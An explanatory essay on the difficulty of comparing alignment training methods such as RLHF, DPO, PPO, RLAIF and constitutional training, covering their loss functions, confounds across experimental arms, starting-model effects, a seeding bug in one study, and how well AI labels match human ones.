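# Why head-to-head comparisons of alignment training methods are hard to run and interpret

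## The training methods and what a controlled comparison holds fixed

In alignment training, developers take a language model that can continue almost any text and train it to behave as they or its users want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons with a simpler training procedure. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model makes the comparisons instead of people, and constitutional training adds a list of written principles.

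Researchers have published many head-to-head comparisons of these methods, and the rankings conflict. This is partly because the methods' names refer to different parts of the training process, so two models that come from "different methods" usually differ in several other ways too.

### Pretraining and example answers

All of these methods start from a pretrained model. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed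 the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer and ignores those of the prompt:

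$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over text. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used around 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, mostly from other models. Both count as SFT, although training a model to imitate GPT-4o is quite different from training it to imitate contractors.

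### Preference pairs and the reward model

Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there may be no single right answer. Picking the better of two answers is easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers the second answer. A record like this, with one prompt, two answers and a label for the better one, is called a preference pair.

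A reward model turns a pile of such pairs into a scoring rule. Developers typically take a copy of the language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number $r(x,y)$, and train it to give preferred answers higher numbers. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

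The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal scores each answer has an even chance of winning. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. If $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, training minimizes the average of

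$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

so a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points costs 0.13, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points costs 2.13.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every answer's score changes none of its predictions. This is why, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data can determine only relative rewards. A reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and two separately trained reward models may use different scales. Researchers therefore tend to compare methods by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (a person or a model) prefers one model's answer to the other's.

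### PPO and DPO

Once developers have a reward model, they could simply train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Without some restraint this goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and hard optimization turns up answers that score well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore charges a price for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

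The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that movement. The penalty for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it lowers the reward by about 0.21 points for an answer that is eight times as likely as it was under the reference model.

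Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF systems, approaches this maximum by trial. The model in training samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. An extra network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between what came and what the value model predicted is the advantage $A$, positive for tokens that turned out better than expected. The update then maximizes

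$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops gaining once it is 20 percent more likely than before. That keeps any single batch from dragging the model too far. Lambert gives one to four such steps per batch as common practice, after which the model samples again. PPO therefore learns from on-policy data, meaning answers that the model in training has itself produced.

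The starting point for DPO is that one can solve the same objective on paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a known result: for any reward function, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted toward high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two answers and one of them scores a point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the ideal model gives the better answer 73 percent of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9 percent.

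The formula is not much use for direct calculation, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains expresses human preferences through the model's own probabilities, and fitting it to the preference pairs means minimizing the average of

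$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Training uses no separate reward model, value model or sampling. At the first step the model equals the reference model, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training then widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on this gap, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO.

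*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO and DPO as two algorithms for the same objective. This is correct algebraically, but the algebra describes an exact optimum, and real runs have a limited set of preference pairs and stop before reaching any optimum. PPO also generates new answers during training, while ordinary DPO learns only from a fixed dataset. Swapping one method for the other therefore changes both the update rule and the answers the model learns from.

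### AI feedback and constitutional training

RLAIF keeps the RLHF pipeline but replaces the human labeller with a language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a general-purpose Google model, PaLM 2 Large, a description of the task, a text and two candidate answers, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2". The order of the candidates influenced the model's preference, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This gives a soft label, such as 60 to 40, which can train a reward model much as a human label would. They also tried direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model. Instead, the labelling model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

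Constitutional training changes more. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced it as a two-stage procedure, with both stages using a "constitution" of short written principles.

The first stage produces example answers. Bai and colleagues took an assistant that RLHF had already made helpful, though not harmless, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In their running example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. They then append an instruction to say what is harmful about that answer, based on one of 16 principles chosen at random, and another to rewrite it. The rewritten answer tells the user that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The assistant went through four rounds of critique and revision per prompt. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate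 pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers from the assistant. This is in effect SFT on model-written examples.

The second stage is RLAIF with principles. The fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. The pair was then presented to a separate pretrained model as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle from another set of 16, and that model's probabilities for the two options became the label. The reward model was trained on these 182,831 AI-labelled pairs and 135,296 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning followed. So about 43 percent of the pairs had human labels, and the pipeline started from an assistant trained with RLHF. It is therefore odd to contrast "constitutional training" with "RLHF", because the first includes so much of the second.

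### What the names leave open

PPO and DPO are algorithms. RLHF and RLAIF differ in whether humans or an AI model provide the preference labels, and neither term specifies the algorithm. Lee and colleagues, for example, used REINFORCE for both, which is older and simpler than PPO. "Constitutional training" covers the written principles, the example answers and the labeller together.

Researchers use the names of these methods inconsistently. Xu and colleagues class DPO as a kind of RLHF without a reward model, while Rafailov and colleagues present it as an alternative to RLHF. Here, RLHF means reinforcement learning with a reward from human preferences. Lambert blames some of the early confusion about RLAIF on the Constitutional AI paper, which introduced that term alongside its own method, and treats constitutional training as the first example of a broader family of methods.

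The components of these methods can also be combined in different ways. According to Lambert, most of the popular preference datasets for DPO and its relatives now get their labels from a strong model, so a single model can easily be trained with both DPO and AI feedback. Written principles can also guide human labellers. Glaese and colleagues, whose 2022 work Lambert cites, used them to make human judgments more accurate.

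The table lists what went into each of seven experimental arms. An arm is a trained model, or group of models, in a comparison. "Source of answers" means whatever wrote the answers in the preference pairs. The arms with reinforcement learning also sample their own answers during training. The InstructGPT row is based on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that set the pattern for RLHF on general instructions. The rows from Rafailov and colleagues and Lee and colleagues describe their summarization experiments.

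| Arm | Starting model | Example answers | Labeller | Source of answers | Algorithm | Principles given to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, RLHF | GPT-3 after SFT | Mostly human-written | People | OpenAI's own models | PPO | None |
| Rafailov and colleagues, PPO | GPT-J after SFT | Human-written summaries | People | A different but similar SFT model | PPO | None |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | GPT-J after SFT | Human-written summaries | People | A different but similar SFT model | DPO | None |
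| Lee and colleagues, RLHF | PaLM 2 Extra-Small after SFT | Summaries from Reddit | People | OpenAI's summary dataset | REINFORCE | None |
| Lee and colleagues, RLAIF | PaLM 2 Extra-Small after SFT | Summaries from Reddit | PaLM 2 Large | OpenAI's summary dataset | REINFORCE | A labelling prompt, no constitution |
| Bai and colleagues, RLHF | Pretrained model | None | People | Models from earlier work | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | None |
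| Bai and colleagues, constitutional | Pretrained model after SFT | AI revisions and AI helpful answers | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | The SFT model for harmlessness, earlier models for helpfulness | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 16 for revision, 16 for labelling |

The DPO and PPO arms from Rafailov and colleagues differ only in the algorithm column, which is about as well controlled as these comparisons get. But the PPO arm also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, which PPO can use and plain DPO cannot. It isn't clear whether a fair test should remove those posts, because they have nothing to do with the update rule, but being able to use them is a real advantage of PPO.

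The arms from Lee and colleagues differ in the labeller and in the prompt that instructs it. Those from Bai and colleagues differ in every column except the algorithm, although they kept the reinforcement learning prompts and settings the same across their runs. They wanted to test whether a whole procedure could work with no human labels for harm. It did, but the comparison doesn't show which of its parts were responsible.

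### Confounds

A confound is a difference between two arms, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Suppose a team trains one model with method A on dataset 1 and another with method B on dataset 2. Against a common baseline, A's model has a win rate of 50 percent and B's has 60 percent. The team cannot tell whether B is the better method, because it never ran A on dataset 2 or B on dataset 1. The table shows three ways those two runs could have turned out.

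| A on dataset 1 (observed) | B on dataset 2 (observed) | A on dataset 2 (missing) | B on dataset 1 (missing) | What would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | Method B is better and the data make no difference |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% | Dataset 2 is better and the methods are equal |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 45% | Dataset 2 is much better and method B is worse |

In the last case, B scores lower than A on each dataset but higher in the published comparison. A bigger test set would make the team more certain that the gap is ten points, but it would not show what causes the gap.

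Comparing published results across papers can lead to the same mistake. Rafailov and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both trained models to summarize Reddit posts, used human preferences collected by OpenAI researchers, and reported win rates against the dataset's reference summaries. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model won about 61 percent of the time, and Lee and colleagues' RLAIF model won 79 percent. This 18-point gap doesn't show that RLAIF is better than DPO. Lee and colleagues' RLHF model won 80 percent, so AI labels can hardly explain the higher score. Rafailov and colleagues' RLHF model won only 57 percent, though it used the same kind of human labels.

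The two models share a method name and were tested on the same task, but their scores are 23 points apart. They had different starting models, algorithms and judges (GPT-4 for one, people for the other). We cannot tell from the two papers how much each difference contributed to the gap.

### Testing a component and testing a recipe

Whether a difference counts as a confound depends on what the comparison is for. Finding out which component causes a gain requires different controls from finding out which complete recipe works best, but the two questions sound similar and papers switch between them.

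To test a component, researchers change one column of the table and hold the others fixed. Lee and colleagues did this for direct RLAIF. To save computing costs, they used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the rater in direct RLAIF, whereas the labels for their main RLAIF arm came from PaLM 2 Large. Comparing only those two arms would not have separated the effect of removing the reward model from the effect of using a smaller labeller. So they also compared direct RLAIF with an RLAIF arm whose labels came from an Extra-Small model.

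Some settings cannot be held fixed across methods. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues varied how far the trained model could stray from the reference model, using $\beta$ values from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target KL distances from 3 to 12 for PPO. These two settings have no common scale, so a comparison can at most equalize the effort put into tuning them.

The effect of one component can also depend on the others. Revised example answers might help a lot before reinforcement learning on AI labels but hardly at all before reinforcement learning on human ones. Detecting this requires testing every combination. Three yes-or-no choices require eight full training runs, which is probably why few papers do it.

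A recipe test fixes the pretrained model, the budget, the test prompts and the judge, and lets everything inside the recipe vary. The extra SFT stage in the constitutional arm is part of what is being tested if the question is whether to adopt constitutional training, but it is a confound if the question is about AI labels.

Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. A component test would give both labellers the same pairs, while a recipe test at equal spending would give the AI-labelled arm more than ten times as many pairs as the human-labelled arm. Human labels could therefore do better than AI labels in the component test but worse in the recipe test.

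Developers mostly face the recipe question. Tülu 3, as Lambert describes it, was trained with SFT, then on about a million preference pairs that included the model's own answers, then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Several recipes from 2026 train separate specialist models and distil them into one. Developers of such systems combine methods instead of choosing one. The component question still matters to them, because they can't tell from a recipe's overall win which stage to keep when the next pretrained model arrives.

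Lambert believes, from years of building such models, that the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that holds more widely, then when a comparison of algorithms uses different starting models, those models affect the results more than the algorithms do.

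## How the starting model changes the ranking

If Lambert is right that the starting model matters more than the choice among DPO's variants, starting every method from the same checkpoint solves only part of the problem. The comparison is fair for that checkpoint, but the methods may rank differently on another. There is some evidence that a starting model's size, its earlier fine-tuning and its knowledge of the test task can each change the ranking.

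### Model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested the effect of model size with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the runs used the same code base and started from the Instruct versions, which Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training and the main test both used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers.

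The SFT arm imitated the dataset's own solutions. The preference methods learned from the model's attempts at the 7,473 training problems. These methods were DPO; IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one; KTO, which needs only single answers marked good or bad; and SimPO, which drops the reference model. SFT and these four methods are offline, meaning they learn from stored answers. At the two smaller sizes only, Li also ran SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers per problem and rewards those that beat the group's average.

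The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. "Strict" scoring requires the answer in a set format, and "flexible" scoring looks for a number anywhere in the response. A dash means Li reports no result.

| Method | 0.5B strict | 1.5B strict | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
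| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – | – |

Among the five offline methods, SFT ranked first at 1.5B and SimPO last, but at 7B, under strict scoring, the two swapped places. Nine of the ten pairs changed order; the exception was IPO, which stayed ahead of KTO. SGRPO also rose from fifth of six at 0.5B to first at 1.5B, although Li tested the 0.5B models without worked examples in the prompt and the 1.5B models with eight.

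### How much of the reversal holds up

SimPO ranks first at 7B under strict scoring but fourth of five under flexible scoring, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. Li reads SimPO's scoring higher under the strict rule than the flexible one as a sign of unusually good formatting. But in the evaluation software Li used, the strict rule takes the number after a set marker, while the flexible rule takes the last number in the response. A model that does better under the strict rule has probably sometimes given the right answer and then kept writing and included another number.

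The 3B results are even harder to interpret. Before training, the 3B model solved 62.9 percent of the problems under flexible scoring but only 10.7 percent under strict scoring, so its strict scores mostly measure formatting. SFT raised the strict score by almost eight points but lowered the flexible score by nearly nineteen, so whether it helped or hurt the model depends on the scoring method.

The 7B runs also differed in which weights were trained. To save memory, Li used LoRA for these runs, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, whereas Li trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. To check whether this affected the results, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3B and found differences of at most 1.6 points. The check is sensible, but it relies on the strict 3B scores, and Li could not repeat it at 7B because the hardware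 could not handle full training at that size.

Every method used the same learning rate, one millionth, at every model size. That may be too low for SFT with LoRA. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a rate 1,250 times higher for it on a 3B Qwen model. Li's 7B model gained only 0.6 points from SFT, so it may hardly have trained. Or it may have had little to learn from GSM8K's reference solutions, because it already solved three quarters of the problems. SFT falls from first to last under both scoring rules, but its data or learning rate could be as much the cause as the method itself.

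Li also found that the study's code never passed the run's seed to PyTorch's data shuffler, which uses seed 0 by default. Runs with different seeds therefore used the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18 percent with all three seeds. After fixing this, Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but SimPO's score fell from 43.4 to an average of 38.7, and all three of its new runs scored below the old figure.

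Li also reran the 3B models, with one or two seeds per method, and DPO's two runs differed by four points. The 7B results predate the fix. Each is effectively a single run, and SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B amounts to 26 of the 1,319 test problems.

### The same settings for every method

SimPO's poor showing at 1.5B has another possible cause. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define its loss as

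$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies a sum over the whole answer. In SimPO it multiplies an average per token, which is a much smaller number, so SimPO needs a larger $\beta$. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, and for DPO they searched between 0.01 and 0.1. Li used 0.1 for both, with $\gamma = 0.5$.

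Let $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. The preferred answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by more than the full margin once $\Delta$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's settings that threshold is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens must be, on geometric average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. In the four main runs by Meng and colleagues, the required factor was between 1.1 and 2.2.

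The settings also change which pairs training concentrates on. The loss gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair the model ranks wrongly by one unit gets a weight of 0.95, and a pair it ranks correctly by one unit gets 0.27. With Li's settings the weights are 0.65 and 0.60, so pairs the model already ranks correctly get almost as much weight as pairs it ranks wrongly.

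Li describes the variants' settings as their published defaults, but SimPO's $\beta$ was about a twentieth of what its developers recommend. Li used the same $\beta$ for every method, and that value was within the usual range for DPO. Li did not run SimPO at the recommended values, so we can't tell how much of its deficit at 1.5B would disappear with them. It is also unclear why SimPO did so well at 7B with such unusual settings.

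Copying the recommended values would not fully solve the problem, because the best $\beta$ seems to vary with the starting model. Meng and colleagues report that a value of 10 worked better in some settings, such as Llama 3 Instruct. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 or 1.5 and reports that results varied relatively little across runs. *ξ-DPO* (2026), by contrast, describes SimPO as highly sensitive to $\beta$, because $\beta$ controls both the size of the updates and how far training ignores pairs that are already well separated. The usual remedy is to tune each method separately, but researchers must then decide how much tuning each one should get.

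### Twenty versions of DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5B-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants of its loss, using five seeds for each. None of the variants significantly beat DPO, which averaged 49.8 percent on GSM8K, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

"Significantly" here means with a p-value below 0.0026. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 62 percent, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, beat DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant in a single test but is not after the correction.

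The correction is reasonable, but with only five seeds the test has little power. Scores varied so much between runs that ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to reach significance. Li's claim that the design has an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point effect can't be right if a four-point effect isn't significant. It is also unclear what the variation between runs represents. Twelve of the 20 versions ended training with identical losses on all five seeds, apparently because of the same shuffling fault, yet every version's accuracy varied between seeds.

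The experiment gives no good reason to prefer any of the variants to DPO at 1.5B, but it doesn't show that they are all equally good. Li puts the effect of the loss function at about one point, yet Li's strict scores for the four preference methods at 7B span 5.6 points. If rankings at small sizes don't carry over to 7B, as Li argues, then a null result at 1.5B doesn't either.

### Mathematics and alignment

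The differences between methods nearly vanished on other tests. Li took 1.5B-parameter models trained on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The best and worst of the five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, or 27 problems out of 5,000. On three tests of general reasoning, the gap was 0.47 points. Without SimPO, the GSM8K gap falls to 8.9 points, which is still much larger than the gaps on the other tests. This suggests that the choice of method mattered mainly on the kind of problem the models had trained on.

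None of these tests measures alignment in the usual sense, and Li's data contains no human preferences or harmful requests. Meng and colleagues found that a ranking of methods on mathematics can be a poor predictor of their ranking on chat. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with nine preference methods on general-purpose prompts, then tested the models on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. SimPO, R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty), and DPO were the three best methods on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, and the three worst on GSM8K. SimPO raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0 to 44.7 percent but lowered its GSM8K score from 68.7 to 50.7.

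### Earlier fine-tuning

Two models of the same size can also have very different training histories. Wiliński and colleagues ran experiments that let us compare the same methods with and without an extra SFT stage. They had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 example answers to prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, half for adults and half for children. Each DPO pair used GPT-5.1's answer as the preferred one and a stored answer from a Qwen model as the rejected one. A Gemini model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Instruct model, with each pair presented in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie and was excluded from the win rate.

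The table compares DPO with two reinforcement learning methods. "Direct reward" uses another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. PARED, which the paper introduces, learns its reward by distinguishing the GPT-5.1 answers from those of the model being trained.

| Method | Qwen 3B, from Instruct | Qwen 3B, after SFT | Gemma 4B, from Instruct | Gemma 4B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
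| SFT alone | 79.0% | – | 50.1% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, DPO did far worse than the two reinforcement learning methods when training started from the Instruct model, but it beat direct reward by eight points when training started after SFT. A paper that tested only one of these starting points could have reported that DPO fails on this task or that it works very well, depending on which one it used.

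However, most of the 35-point change came from SFT. SFT alone reached 79.0 percent, and DPO added about three points, with overlapping confidence intervals. When DPO started from the Instruct model, it may have changed the model too little. The judge's choice depended on the order of the answers in 344 of 800 comparisons for DPO, against 139 for SFT, which would make sense if DPO's answers were still close to the original model's.

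Changing the starting model here also changed the reference model, because DPO after SFT used the SFT model as its reference. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of reference model can itself matter a good deal.

On Gemma, running SFT first raised DPO's score by only seven points, and direct reward was the best method from both starting points. But SFT had little overall effect on Gemma, and the rejected answers in Gemma's DPO pairs came from Qwen, so Gemma learned to avoid another model's answers, which may have little to do with its own mistakes. Wiliński and colleagues used one judge and did not measure variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table could be noise.

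Meng and colleagues also compared methods starting from a pretrained model they had fine-tuned themselves ("Base") and from one its developers had already fine-tuned ("Instruct"). On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, DPO ranked second of nine methods with Mistral Base and seventh with Mistral Instruct, while CPO went from seventh to first. SimPO ranked first or second both times. The rankings of the leading methods changed much less on Llama 3.

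The training data changed along with the starting model. The Base runs used answers from a public dataset, while the Instruct runs used new answers generated by the starting model. CPO's answers were also about 50 percent longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard has no penalty for length.

Starting every method from the SFT model that scores best may not avoid these problems. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports many cases with reasoning models in which a higher score after SFT did not lead to a higher score after reinforcement learning, and in some of them the final result was substantially worse.

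### What the model already knows

Researchers have reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved models even when the reward was random, when it favoured wrong answers, or when training used a single problem. Many of these results came from Qwen models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, asked whether the results would hold for other models and tasks.

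Wu and colleagues measured how well a model already fits a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@16 of 81 percent, so it can solve the problem even though a single attempt usually fails. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with correct, random and incorrect rewards. The table shows three of their tests: MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems; SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles; and Operation, a set of problems with newly defined arithmetic operations.

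| Model and test | Before training | Correct reward | Random reward | Incorrect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

On MATH500, a random reward gave Qwen more than half the gain of a correct one but made Llama worse. Llama did benefit from random and incorrect rewards on Operation, where its pass@k was high. The correct reward worked best in every case. Wu and colleagues conclude that bad rewards can bring out an ability a model already has but do little to teach it a new one.

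The same pattern appeared when they changed the method instead of the reward. Training Qwen only on its wrong answers, by making them less likely, gave 68.7 percent on MATH500, and training only on its right answers gave 70.3 percent. On SynLogic the two methods scored 1.5 and 24.8 percent, so someone who compared them only on mathematics would conclude that they perform about equally well.

Some of the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, it completed 21 percent of them word for word, compared with 4 percent for Llama. But neither model could complete any of the Operation problems this way, so memorization can't easily explain the gains on those problems.

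Fit between model and task does not fully explain the results. Incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on a set of counterfactual questions that Wu and colleagues class as a good fit for both. The study also tested only two models, which differ in training as well as developer. The Qwen model was only pretrained, while the Llama model had also been instruction-tuned.

Li's study used only Qwen on mathematics, the combination that produced many of the strange results. Its rankings may therefore partly reflect how well each method brings out abilities Qwen already has. The same could happen in a comparison of human and AI feedback. If the starting model can already do the task, even poor labels may improve it, so a tie between human and AI labels would be weak evidence that they are equally good.

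## Human labels, AI labels and stronger teachers

When a language model replaces human labellers, its labels may match people's preferences better or worse than human labels do, and their errors may be more systematic. AI labels are also much cheaper. The labelling model is often far larger than the model being trained, so it can pass on knowledge that the smaller model lacks. A comparison of RLHF with RLAIF mixes all of these effects, although readers usually want to know only whether AI labels are as good as human ones.

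### Agreement and consistency

Researchers usually judge an AI labeller by how often it picks the same answer as a person. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78 percent of summary pairs, counting only pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. They compared this with an estimate that two people agree on 73 to 77 percent of pairs in the same dataset. The high-confidence pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison overstates how well the model does relative to people.

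The agreement rate also depends on the prompt given to the labelling model. The same model's agreement on summaries ranged from 69.8 to 78.0 percent across prompts. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that AI labels agreed with human ones more often when the labelling model scored each answer separately than when it chose between two.

No labeller could match human labels 100 percent of the time, because people disagree with each other. Suppose each person independently picks the answer most people prefer with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree 75 percent of the time, $p$ is about 0.85, so even a labeller that always picked the answer most people prefer would match a given person only about 85 percent of the time.

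*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence that part of the disagreement between models and people is variation among people. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' agreement with people was 0.08 higher on average when their labels were compared with the human coders' majority vote instead of the coders' individual labels.

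An agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a labeller makes, and a noisy labeller and a biased one could agree with people equally often. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise, high-bias. The difference matters because training can average out noise. If people flip a quarter of their labels at random, an answer that should win 80 percent of its comparisons wins 65 percent. The measured preference is weaker but still favours the right answer, and more labels make it clearer. If an AI labeller always favours the more confident-sounding answer, more labels only reinforce the error.

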